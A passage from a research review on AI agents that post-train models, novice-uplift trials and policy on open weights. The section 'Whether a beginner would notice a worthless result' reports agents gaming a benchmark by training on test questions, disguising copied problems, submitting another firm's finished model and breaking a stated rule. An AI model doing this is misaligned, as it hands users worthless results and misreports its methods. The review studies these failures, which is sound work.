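| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | | 13.1% |

By November the leading agent had reportedly reached 43.8% under version 1.2, which is not comparable with earlier versions.

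Open-weight agents have largely caught up with the closed agents in this table. In the first results, the best open-weight agent trailed Opus 4.6 by more than nine points. Kimi K3 now trails Opus 4.8 by less than two points, and repeated runs of the same agent often differ by that much.

The results in the last column call for more caution. Gao and colleagues used a less powerful processor, gave every agent written guidance, and downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that other agents had found in published runs, although finding data is one of the skills the benchmark is meant to test. They also ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models at the highest reasoning setting and OpenAI's at a medium one. DeepSeek's agent used distillation, which means training the small model on answers from a larger one, in 10 of its 28 tasks. The GPT agents never tried it. The rules allow distillation,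 but Gao and colleagues suggest that it may be a fairly simple way to raise a score, though that would give a research group no reason to object to it if it worked.

### Teaching agents the know-how

Two projects tested whether engineers' practical knowledge can be passed on to agents, which bears directly on the dispute over tacit knowledge. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) put this knowledge into written instructions for an agent to look at the scoring program before preparing data, try a small run before a large one, use one training program throughout, and log every attempt. With these instructions and some ready-made scripts, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and the score of the weaker, open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1% to 19.6%.

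The instructions helped partly by preventing routine mistakes. Without the part on evaluation, 22.8% of the agent's attempts to run a test failed, compared with 7.6% with the full instructions. On one base model, leaving out any one of the parts on training, evaluation or record-keeping lowered the score below that of an agent with no instructions. Partial instructions may therefore be worse than none, but repeated runs are needed to confirm this.

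Gao and colleagues trained the know-how into a model. They turned published research datasets into 281 practice tasks, let strong agents attempt them, and kept the records of 324 sessions that avoided known mistakes and improved a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these records. Before fine-tuning, it completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench tasks and improved the base model in 11. Afterwards, it completed a run in all 28 and improved the base model in 26.

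One of the mistakes they screened out illustrates this know-how. A model has to produce a special marker to end its answer. If the person training it doesn't set the right marker, the model may give a correct answer and then keep writing until it reaches the length limit. This happened in 23 of 100 sessions that Gao and colleagues examined, and in 14 of another 100 after they added a warning to the agents' instructions. A beginner would see only that the model keeps writing, and might collect more data instead of changing the one setting that would fix the problem.

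Much of the skill can therefore be written down, or at least learned from records of other agents' work. This is evidence against the strict reading of the laser study, in which nobody learns a technique without contact with someone who has mastered it. But the evidence only covers work that is done on a computer and ends in a score. The resulting agent is also still uneven. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model that Gao and colleagues trained closed 95% of the gap with the makers' versions in function calling, but none of it in competition mathematics. Few of the practice sessions on hard mathematics had improved a model, so it had little to learn from.

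This agent is also small. Its 35 billion weights would take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits each, which fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, although Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the agent works as well when compressed that far. A group could keep both the agent and the model it trains on its own machines.

### Training by trial and error

Most agents in PostTrainBench used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, is harder to set up. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build this kind of training themselves. Its six tasks range from training with fixed rules to training in which the model acts in an environment and learns from the results.

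One agent raised a model's score on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, from 5.97 to 93.28. It first trained the model on examples, then let it learn from its own attempts. On DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through research, agents gained only 2.75 points, which is within the test's random variation. Learning from attempts gave the best final result only on ALFWorld, while supervised training on examples alone did better on the other tasks within the budget.

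The improvement on interactive tasks again depended heavily on which model drove the agent, ranging from almost nothing to 78 percentage points with the same surrounding program. A user who wants this kind of training therefore has to pick both a good agent and a suitable task, and can't tell from a failed run which choice was wrong.

### Whether a beginner would notice a worthless result

Agents sometimes raised their scores by breaking the rules. Rank and colleagues had another AI model inspect the code from each run, and it flagged 23 cases in the later batch of agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and once renamed the functions to make the copies look new. After its own attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B.

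Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. The evidence for a general link is weak, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags. The inspecting model can also miss shortcuts or flag legitimate work.

To someone without research training, a worthless result looks like an excellent one. Suppose the housing group gives an agent all 1,000 of its hand-labelled letters and asks for the highest possible accuracy. The agent trains on every letter, and the model then gets 98% of them right but only 80% of new ones. Nothing in the agent's final report would look wrong. The group can prevent this without reading any code by keeping the 300 letters for its final test on a computer that the agent can't reach. Many social scientists would think of this,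 but a person with no research training probably wouldn't.

That check doesn't catch everything. If the agent had secretly submitted someone else's finished model, that model might label the hidden letters very well and the labels would be usable, but the group's paper would describe the method falsely. In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that the rules forbade using OpenAI's API to produce training data, then did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text available to the model. If an agent sent patient records to an outside service, the harm would be unrelated to accuracy, and the hospital might discover it only from its network logs. Preventing this requires someone who knows how to restrict the agent's internet access.

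Some cases would be hard even for an expert to judge. The function-calling test's questions are on Hugging Face in a section labelled as training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used them for training. Opus 4.6 looked at which test questions a model got wrong and wrote training examples to fix those failures, which Rank and colleagues also count as contamination. Yu and colleagues' instructions require something quite similar, since the agent has to read 15 scored test answers after each round and plan the next round around the errors. This is good practice when a separate final test exists but inflates the score otherwise, so the user has to know whether there is one.

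### Clinicians who direct an agent

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), medical specialists described what they needed in ordinary language, and an agent, Claude Opus 4.6, built models to read medical images. Although these are not language models, the division of labour is the same. For each of 12 tasks, the agent turned the request into a specification for the specialist to check, wrote a first version of the model, then tried up to 30 changes, keeping only those that improved the result on a validation set.

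The best example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a drain, so many X-rays of the condition also show a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss untreated patients, the ones who matter most. When the request included this knowledge, which clinicians have, the share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains made no difference. The model also got better at judging images without drains in every patient group tested.

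The instructions the agent wrote for using this model show why somebody has to check them. In the shortened version printed in the paper, the agent says that the default setting avoids false alarms and detects about 60% of cases, then justifies this by noting that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm. That is a reason to use a setting that misses fewer cases, even if it raises more false alarms. The shortening may have removed a connecting sentence, but a doctor would notice the contradiction and ask about it. A user who didn't know the condition might accept the explanation because each half sounds reasonable.

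AI engineers had also written instructions that set how to divide the data and measure success, and they kept the test images away from the agent throughout. The clinicians therefore didn't need to know why a hidden test set matters. Six clinicians tried the system and filled in a questionnaire. All agreed that the agent understood their goals, and all wanted extensive outside testing before any clinical use. Their answers record impressions and can't show whether the clinicians would have caught a bad model.

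A tool called DDAP asks scientists more of the questions that an engineer would ask. *From Intent to AI Pipelines* (Ali, Galasso-Carbonnel and Sahraoui, 2026) describes how it leads the user from a research problem to a description of the available computers, then to a plan and finally to code. The user confirms the aims, data and limits at each stage. The resulting models were competitive with expert-built ones on several tasks but weaker at grouping texts by topic. The comparison covered only the finished models, so it doesn't show whether a scientist new to AI would answer the tool's questions well.

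### From implementation to judgement

These tests support the view that agents are moving the need for skill from implementation to judgement. An agent can already install software, write a training program, find data, fix most errors and run dozens of experiments overnight. It can supply nearly all the skills called for in the methods guides that software or a few weeks of teaching would otherwise provide. The user still has to decide what to measure, supply examples that measure it, and recognise when a result is too good to be true. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) similarly distinguishes coding, which AI tools do well, from framing the problem, where they need human guidance.

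This boundary can move. Opus 4.5 measured a baseline and filtered out test problems without being told how, which many people would call judgement. Yu and colleagues turned more of that judgement into written rules. Agents are likely to take over any decision that can be scored, because developers can train them on it, as Gao and colleagues did. But somebody who understands the question must label some letters before an agent can be scored on deciding whether a tenant's complaint about noise is really about fairness.

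More worryingly, people may learn judgement by doing the implementation themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, those who used coding agents got more done but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. The agents also hid differences in the students' underlying skill, so a supervisor who sees two working programs may not know which student could explain a failure. If this also happens with model training, agents would help established researchers immediately but give new researchers fewer chances to learn to recognise suspicious results.

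PostTrainBench doesn't show how much an untrained person gains from using an agent, because no person took part under the same conditions. Its results show what an agent does with a well-defined goal, which a beginner seldom has.

### If the best agents are closed

A group can use a closed agent to adapt an open-weight model, as it would if it repeated the run with Opus 4.5 and Gemma 3. The trained weights and scripts belong to the group and keep working if the provider withdraws the agent, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June. Other researchers could still rerun the scripts, but they couldn't repeat the decisions that led to them. This matters little for a labelling project but a great deal for research on agents.

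Depending on a closed agent would still restrict who benefits, and a group without engineers would be least able to continue if it lost access. An agent also has to read data to fix problems with it. The housing group chose open weights partly because it is not allowed to send residents' letters to an outside service, but a closed agent that read the letters would be sending them to one. The group could have the agent develop its scripts on invented letters and then run them on the real ones itself, but it would have to fix any error that only the real letters caused without the agent's help.

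The gap between open and closed agents on this kind of work currently looks small enough that few groups would have to accept those terms. Kimi K3 nearly matches Opus 4.8 in the official version 1.1 results, although a group would need about twenty processors to run it privately. The 35-billion-weight agent needs much less equipment and scored about as well as GPT-5.5 in the same set-up. Groups with confidential data may find a weaker agent on their own machines more useful than the strongest agent hosted elsewhere.

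## Trials with people new to a field

Researchers run randomised trials to measure how much an untrained person gains from a capable model, which the tests of agents do not cover. They give some participants a model, let the others use ordinary resources such as web search, and compare how well the two groups do. The main trials are in biology, data science, writing and medicine. Almost all used closed models, so they are indirect evidence about open-weight models.

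### Performance, reach and learning

A model improves performance if it helps a biologist who already programs finish an analysis in an hour instead of a day. It extends reach if it helps a biologist who has never programmed complete the same analysis. If that biologist can repeat the analysis a month later without the model, they have also learned something. Measuring reach requires participants who could not otherwise do the task, and measuring learning requires testing them again without the model.

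People often call all of these gains "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it suggests an improvement that the evidence may not support, and because researchers use it for different questions. Gains in performance and reach both seem to be common. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 software developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they could not do before. Of the answers, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond the developers' reach. The answers are self-reported, and all the developers could already program.

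### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory technique.

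The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5, all of them closed. The other 76 participants had only the internet, with language models blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

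The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the table, the ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, followed by its 95% interval.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
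| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant. This doesn't show that the models had no effect, because the interval is compatible with models making success anywhere from four times less likely to two and a half times more likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

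Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. By that estimate, if 10% of novices would succeed without a model, about 14% would succeed with one. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that models provide at least some benefit.

Growing cells is the task where a benefit is most likely. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit, which makes significance easier to reach, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Without adjustment, four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

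People with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group completed the step. Models seem to have helped people get started. In the DNA task, for example, participants with models asked for materials sooner, but they didn't ask for the right ones any sooner, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

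Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like more easily from a demonstration than from text. This fits the idea that laboratory skill is largely tacit. But more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, so people can learn at least some of that skill without personal contact.

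### Biology questions answered on a computer

Gains were much larger on computer-based work with models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people who were new to biology on difficult questions and programming tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the written questions. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one programming task each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use a model.

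Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The gain is large, although novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with models did better than experts without them. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half. With the same time or the same models, the experts might have outscored the novices.

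The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. They would have scored higher by copying that model's answers, but they had no good way of knowing this. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models. Using a model therefore improved their judgement somewhat but did not make it reliable.

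Much of the gain may have come from models helping people find the relevant literature. When Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key research paper for a long virology problem, people with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues think people with models had no advantage because nobody had to search for the literature. The result is a little uncertain because the instructions to participants left out part of one question. If this explanation is right, a good reading list from a supervisor could replace some of what the model provides.

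*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants and scoring. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants, though new to biology, had experience testing language models. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell-growing task, though nearly all of their participants had little experience.

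### Consultants doing data science

An older trial, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, tested both what people could do with AI and what they learned from using it. In early 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues recruited 986 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group and randomly gave half of them ChatGPT with GPT-4, a closed model, and a short course on using it. The others got a course on using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from cleaning data with a program, judging statistical analyses, and building a model to predict football results. ChatGPT could not solve any of the tasks alone. About half of the consultants finished both of their tasks.

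Forty-four of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their average score was the benchmark. In the programming task, consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points below the benchmark, and those without it scored 63 points below. In statistics, the gaps were 12 and 32 points. ChatGPT also raised consultants' scores in the prediction task by about 18 points, but they remained well behind the data scientists. The gains in programming and statistics were largest for people with the least programming experience.

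The programming score counts correct steps, which can make the result look better than it was. A researcher who gets nine steps out of ten right may still end up with a corrupted dataset. Only five people with ChatGPT got the whole task right, and nobody without it did.

Afterwards, the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. This supports the claim that people who had practised with ChatGPT learned no more than people who had practised with ordinary websites. Wiles and colleagues go further and conclude that people retain little or no knowledge once they lose access to the tool, but there was no similar test beforehand, so both groups may have learned a little. The ChatGPT group also became more confident in the tool. For each of four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than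 the other group did.

How much AI helps people new to a field may also depend on how far that field is from their own. In a randomised experiment at a large British firm, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, compared specialists with people from closely related and more distant occupations. Participants planned an article and then wrote it, some with the firm's own AI tool (Fortune, 2026). The tool narrowed the gap with specialists more for people from related occupations than for those from distant ones, and more in planning than in writing. In research, such a tool would help an economist who takes up computational sociology more than a historian who takes up virology, and both might find it easier to design a project than to carry it out.

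### Whether the results apply to open models

Only one large trial in this group tested open-weight models, and it concerned medical decisions rather than research. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and what to do. Some participants used the closed model GPT-4o or one of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Command R+. The control group used any source they liked.

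People who used a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, according to the journal's summary on Nature Asia. In 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Releasing a model's weights would not by itself solve either problem.

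| Trial | Models | Open-weight | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models of mid-2025 | No | Reach |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | Not the models listed here | Reach |
| Wiles and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Reach, and learning over a few hours |
| Vendraminelli and colleagues | The firm's own tool | Private tool | Performance of specialists, reach of others |
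| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Llama 3 and Command R+ | Reach, in medical decisions |

For a gain with a closed model to carry over to an open one, several things have to be true:

1. The open model has to be about as good at the task in question. A similar average score on benchmarks is not enough, since open models trail much further in some kinds of scientific work than in programming. In the laboratory trial it would also have had to understand photographs, which 60% of the model group uploaded.
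2. It needs similar tools. Participants in the biology study used Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, in 37.5% of the tasks they did with models. A download of weights does not include a service like that.
3. The novice has to get the model running. The trials provided ready-made access, which a hosting company could also do, but someone who runs the weights at home has to manage the installation first.
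4. The novice has to use it about as well. A model that gives equally good answers to an expert's questions may cope less well with a beginner's vague ones.

If any of these conditions fails for some people, the average gain shrinks. Suppose an open model would raise novices' accuracy from 5% to 17%, as the closed models did in the biology study, but only 60% of novices get it working. Average accuracy across all novices would then be about 12%, a gain of 7 percentage points instead of 12.

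Hong and colleagues' participants used models without the usual safety filters, so the public versions might have helped them less. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is also unclear whether such safeguards can last on open-weight models, but this matters more for deciding whether to release a model than for estimating what novices can do.

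### How quickly trials go out of date

The models used in the laboratory and biology trials are now about a year and a half old. By most estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones, the best open-weight models have caught up with the trial models in general ability. But even if all the conditions held, the trials would show what open models could do for novices some time ago, not what the best open or closed models can do today.

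Such delays are normal for trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Mozilla estimated that the length of software task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models released 21 months later can handle software tasks about fourteen times as long.

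Better models would remove some of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues saw. Newer models should give wrong DNA sequences less often, because those are errors in knowledge and reasoning. A better chatbot will help less with clumsy pipetting, though laboratory robots could take over some manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks. The lack of a significant effect in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the DNA task today and somewhat better evidence about the work people still do by hand.

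Researchers can avoid much of the delay by testing a model before its release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts. Trials much larger than the laboratory one are therefore practical, at least for work that doesn't need a laboratory.

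### What months of practice might change

One objection to all of these trials is that they are too short. In 90 minutes, a consultant has little chance to learn which of ChatGPT's answers to distrust, and Wiles and colleagues expect longer practice to have different effects on learning. Hong and colleagues' participants had only a four-hour course on using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The model group was ahead on nearly every step when the trial ended, so more of its members might have finished with another eight weeks.

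The laboratory trial was not especially short, though, with up to 156 hours of work per person. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models came to think models would have helped them more. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real advantage. Extra time would also help people without models, so it would strengthen the case for models only if the gap between the groups widened.

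Practicing with a model can hinder learning. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate results but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, though much depends on how people use it. In a logic-puzzle study described in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who struggle may be more likely to ask, so this comparison alone does not prove that the help caused the difference.

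The evidence covering the longest period comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a practice record that looked more like AI use was associated with slower growth in skill. This association did not appear among users linked to the teams for two leading international contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a bigger shift towards AI-style practice was associated with better results when AI was forbidden. The study's explanation is that some programmers use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising, and that mainly the first group gets through qualifying contests. Because nobody assigned the programmers to use AI, other differences between them could also explain the results.

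Months of practice would probably increase reach, since people would get better at asking questions and spotting common errors. Learning the underlying skill depends more on attempting problems themselves before asking. A proper test would follow novices for at least six months and regularly assess them with and without the model. *(Im)Paired Programming* gave its students a skills test at the start, so that a later study could test them again.

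People who use a model for work they have not learned to do themselves can do that work only while they have access to the model. The consultants would have lost most of their new abilities if OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4. They could have kept those abilities with a downloaded model, but none of these trials measured that advantage.

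## Policy choices on weights, computing power and training

Governments can help researchers use open-weight models by acting on weights, computing power or skills. Most of the political argument in 2026 was about weights. In July, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter against restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories now include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Anthropic or any universities.

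### Restricting who may release or use weights

Governments can restrict the developers who publish weights or the people who use them. After a release, they can restrict only use, because nobody can recall the weights and users can remove the model's safeguards. American law also can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, so proposals in Washington mostly concern use.

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, make the most detailed case for such restrictions. Their report, which the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published on 20 November, compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one,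 alter and rename it, and build it into a product without disclosing its origin.

The lawmakers make 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that federal cybersecurity grants could no longer pay for them. None of this is a general ban on private use. The House Committee on Homeland Security quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen accepted that American companies have practical reasons to choose these models.

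The recommendations have no legal force. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). The chairmen want to extend it to other Chinese models, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so both committees will have new chairs in January.

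A rule on federal contracts could affect university groups that work under them, but it would not affect groups that rely on research grants. By Dunivin's estimates for 2026, a complete ban on Chinese models would disrupt about a third of the open-weight work by authors with no visible link to China. Many of these authors could switch to Gemma or gpt-oss, but they would have to measure the new model's errors from scratch.

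Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban for a different reason. In a post Anthropic published in late July, he argues that barring American businesses from using these models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that the head of Nvidia also spoke against a ban, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did so indirectly.

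The chairmen could reply that they worry less about criminals than about dependence on Chinese developers and hidden behaviour in models that handle sensitive data. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds them vague on hidden behaviour, since any AI system might have flaws that ordinary tests miss. Uren is more impressed by DoorDash's precautions. The company treats all model output as untrusted and checks the model's files with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file changes. A research group can run the same check with a few commands, but it reveals only tampering after release, not behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Such behaviour would matter little to a group that tests its labels against human ones, but much more to a group whose agent can read and send files.

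### Targeted controls and testing

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities, would be exempt. The first two measures could affect even researchers who never buy a restricted chip. Chinese developers make many of the best free models, and Amodei expects a chip shortage to hold back their training. If he is right, researchers would have weaker free models to download in later years.

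A rule on distillation could also restrict ordinary research, because training a small model on a larger one's answers is a standard technique. Amodei and the signatories of the open letter have disagreed publicly, but both want targeted legal measures against improper extraction. The signatories also want lawmakers not to restrict the technique itself.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Amodei's testing rule would formally apply to both kinds equally, but it would probably burden open models more. The developer of a closed model can release it to a few customers and repair faults later, while the developer of an open model cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. Amodei would answer that this is a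 good reason to test open models before release.

The European Union's AI Act already ties its requirements to capability. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or not, must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

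These rules place little burden on researchers who adapt a model. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. For other work, the Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. If nobody can estimate how much computing the original used, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations. Continued pretraining of a model with 8 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, about a seventieth of that threshold.

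The White House, by contrast, has reportedly exempted open-weight models from its new safety tests, which are voluntary and cover closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American developers at a closed meeting on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports the same for American ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the government had still not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders can't check what the exemption covers or what would end it.

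### Leaving release free and using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assumes that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI keeps falling, so governments could prevent its spread only with increasingly intrusive controls. She wants society to strengthen its defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first developer reaching an ability and many others having it.

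The lag between closed and open-weight models is a long enough buffer if defenders can discover what the new models can do, develop a remedy and put it in place before the lag ends. In July, AISI estimated that this lag was four to seven months in cybersecurity. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites this estimate to argue that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own.

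One case fits the short end of that range. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If software companies had taken a month to discover a flaw and another to repair it, their customers would have had three months to install the repair. A large bank can probably do that, but a rural hospital with one technician might not, so the approach assumes that defenders have skills of their own.

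The House chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker used an open-source AI tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. They treat the episode as an early warning. It shows that attackers already use open models, but not whether this attacker would have failed without one.

Biology raises a harder problem for Toner's approach. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, which a lag of a few months could not cover. Defenders can start before a particular threat appears, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving outbreak detection. They may also have longer than the lag suggests, because laboratory work requires more than a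 model's weights. But the laboratory trial with novices was too small and too old to justify delaying preparations.

Testing closed models before release could give defenders more time. Xinhua reports that a June executive order lets the government access certain models during the 30 days before their release. Added to a five-month lag, this would give defenders up to 20% more time, but only if officials passed on what they learned. Whether they would is hard to judge because the framework has not been published.

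A House bill would require AI companies to give the maintainers of important open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix security weaknesses, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill appears to be the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June with a section on supporting these maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers, so access would help most if it came with paid time to fix what the models find.

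### Paying for open models

The House chairmen and the signatories of the open letter disagree about Chinese models but agree that the United States needs better open models of its own. The chairmen propose a national initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading closed models for training. Federal agencies would be early customers. Uren considers this the best idea in the report, though he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist letting rivals train on their models' output.

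Demand for open models is already high. Uren cites figures showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter in August. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API, but that figure compares expensive models with cheap ones and excludes the cost of running weights privately.

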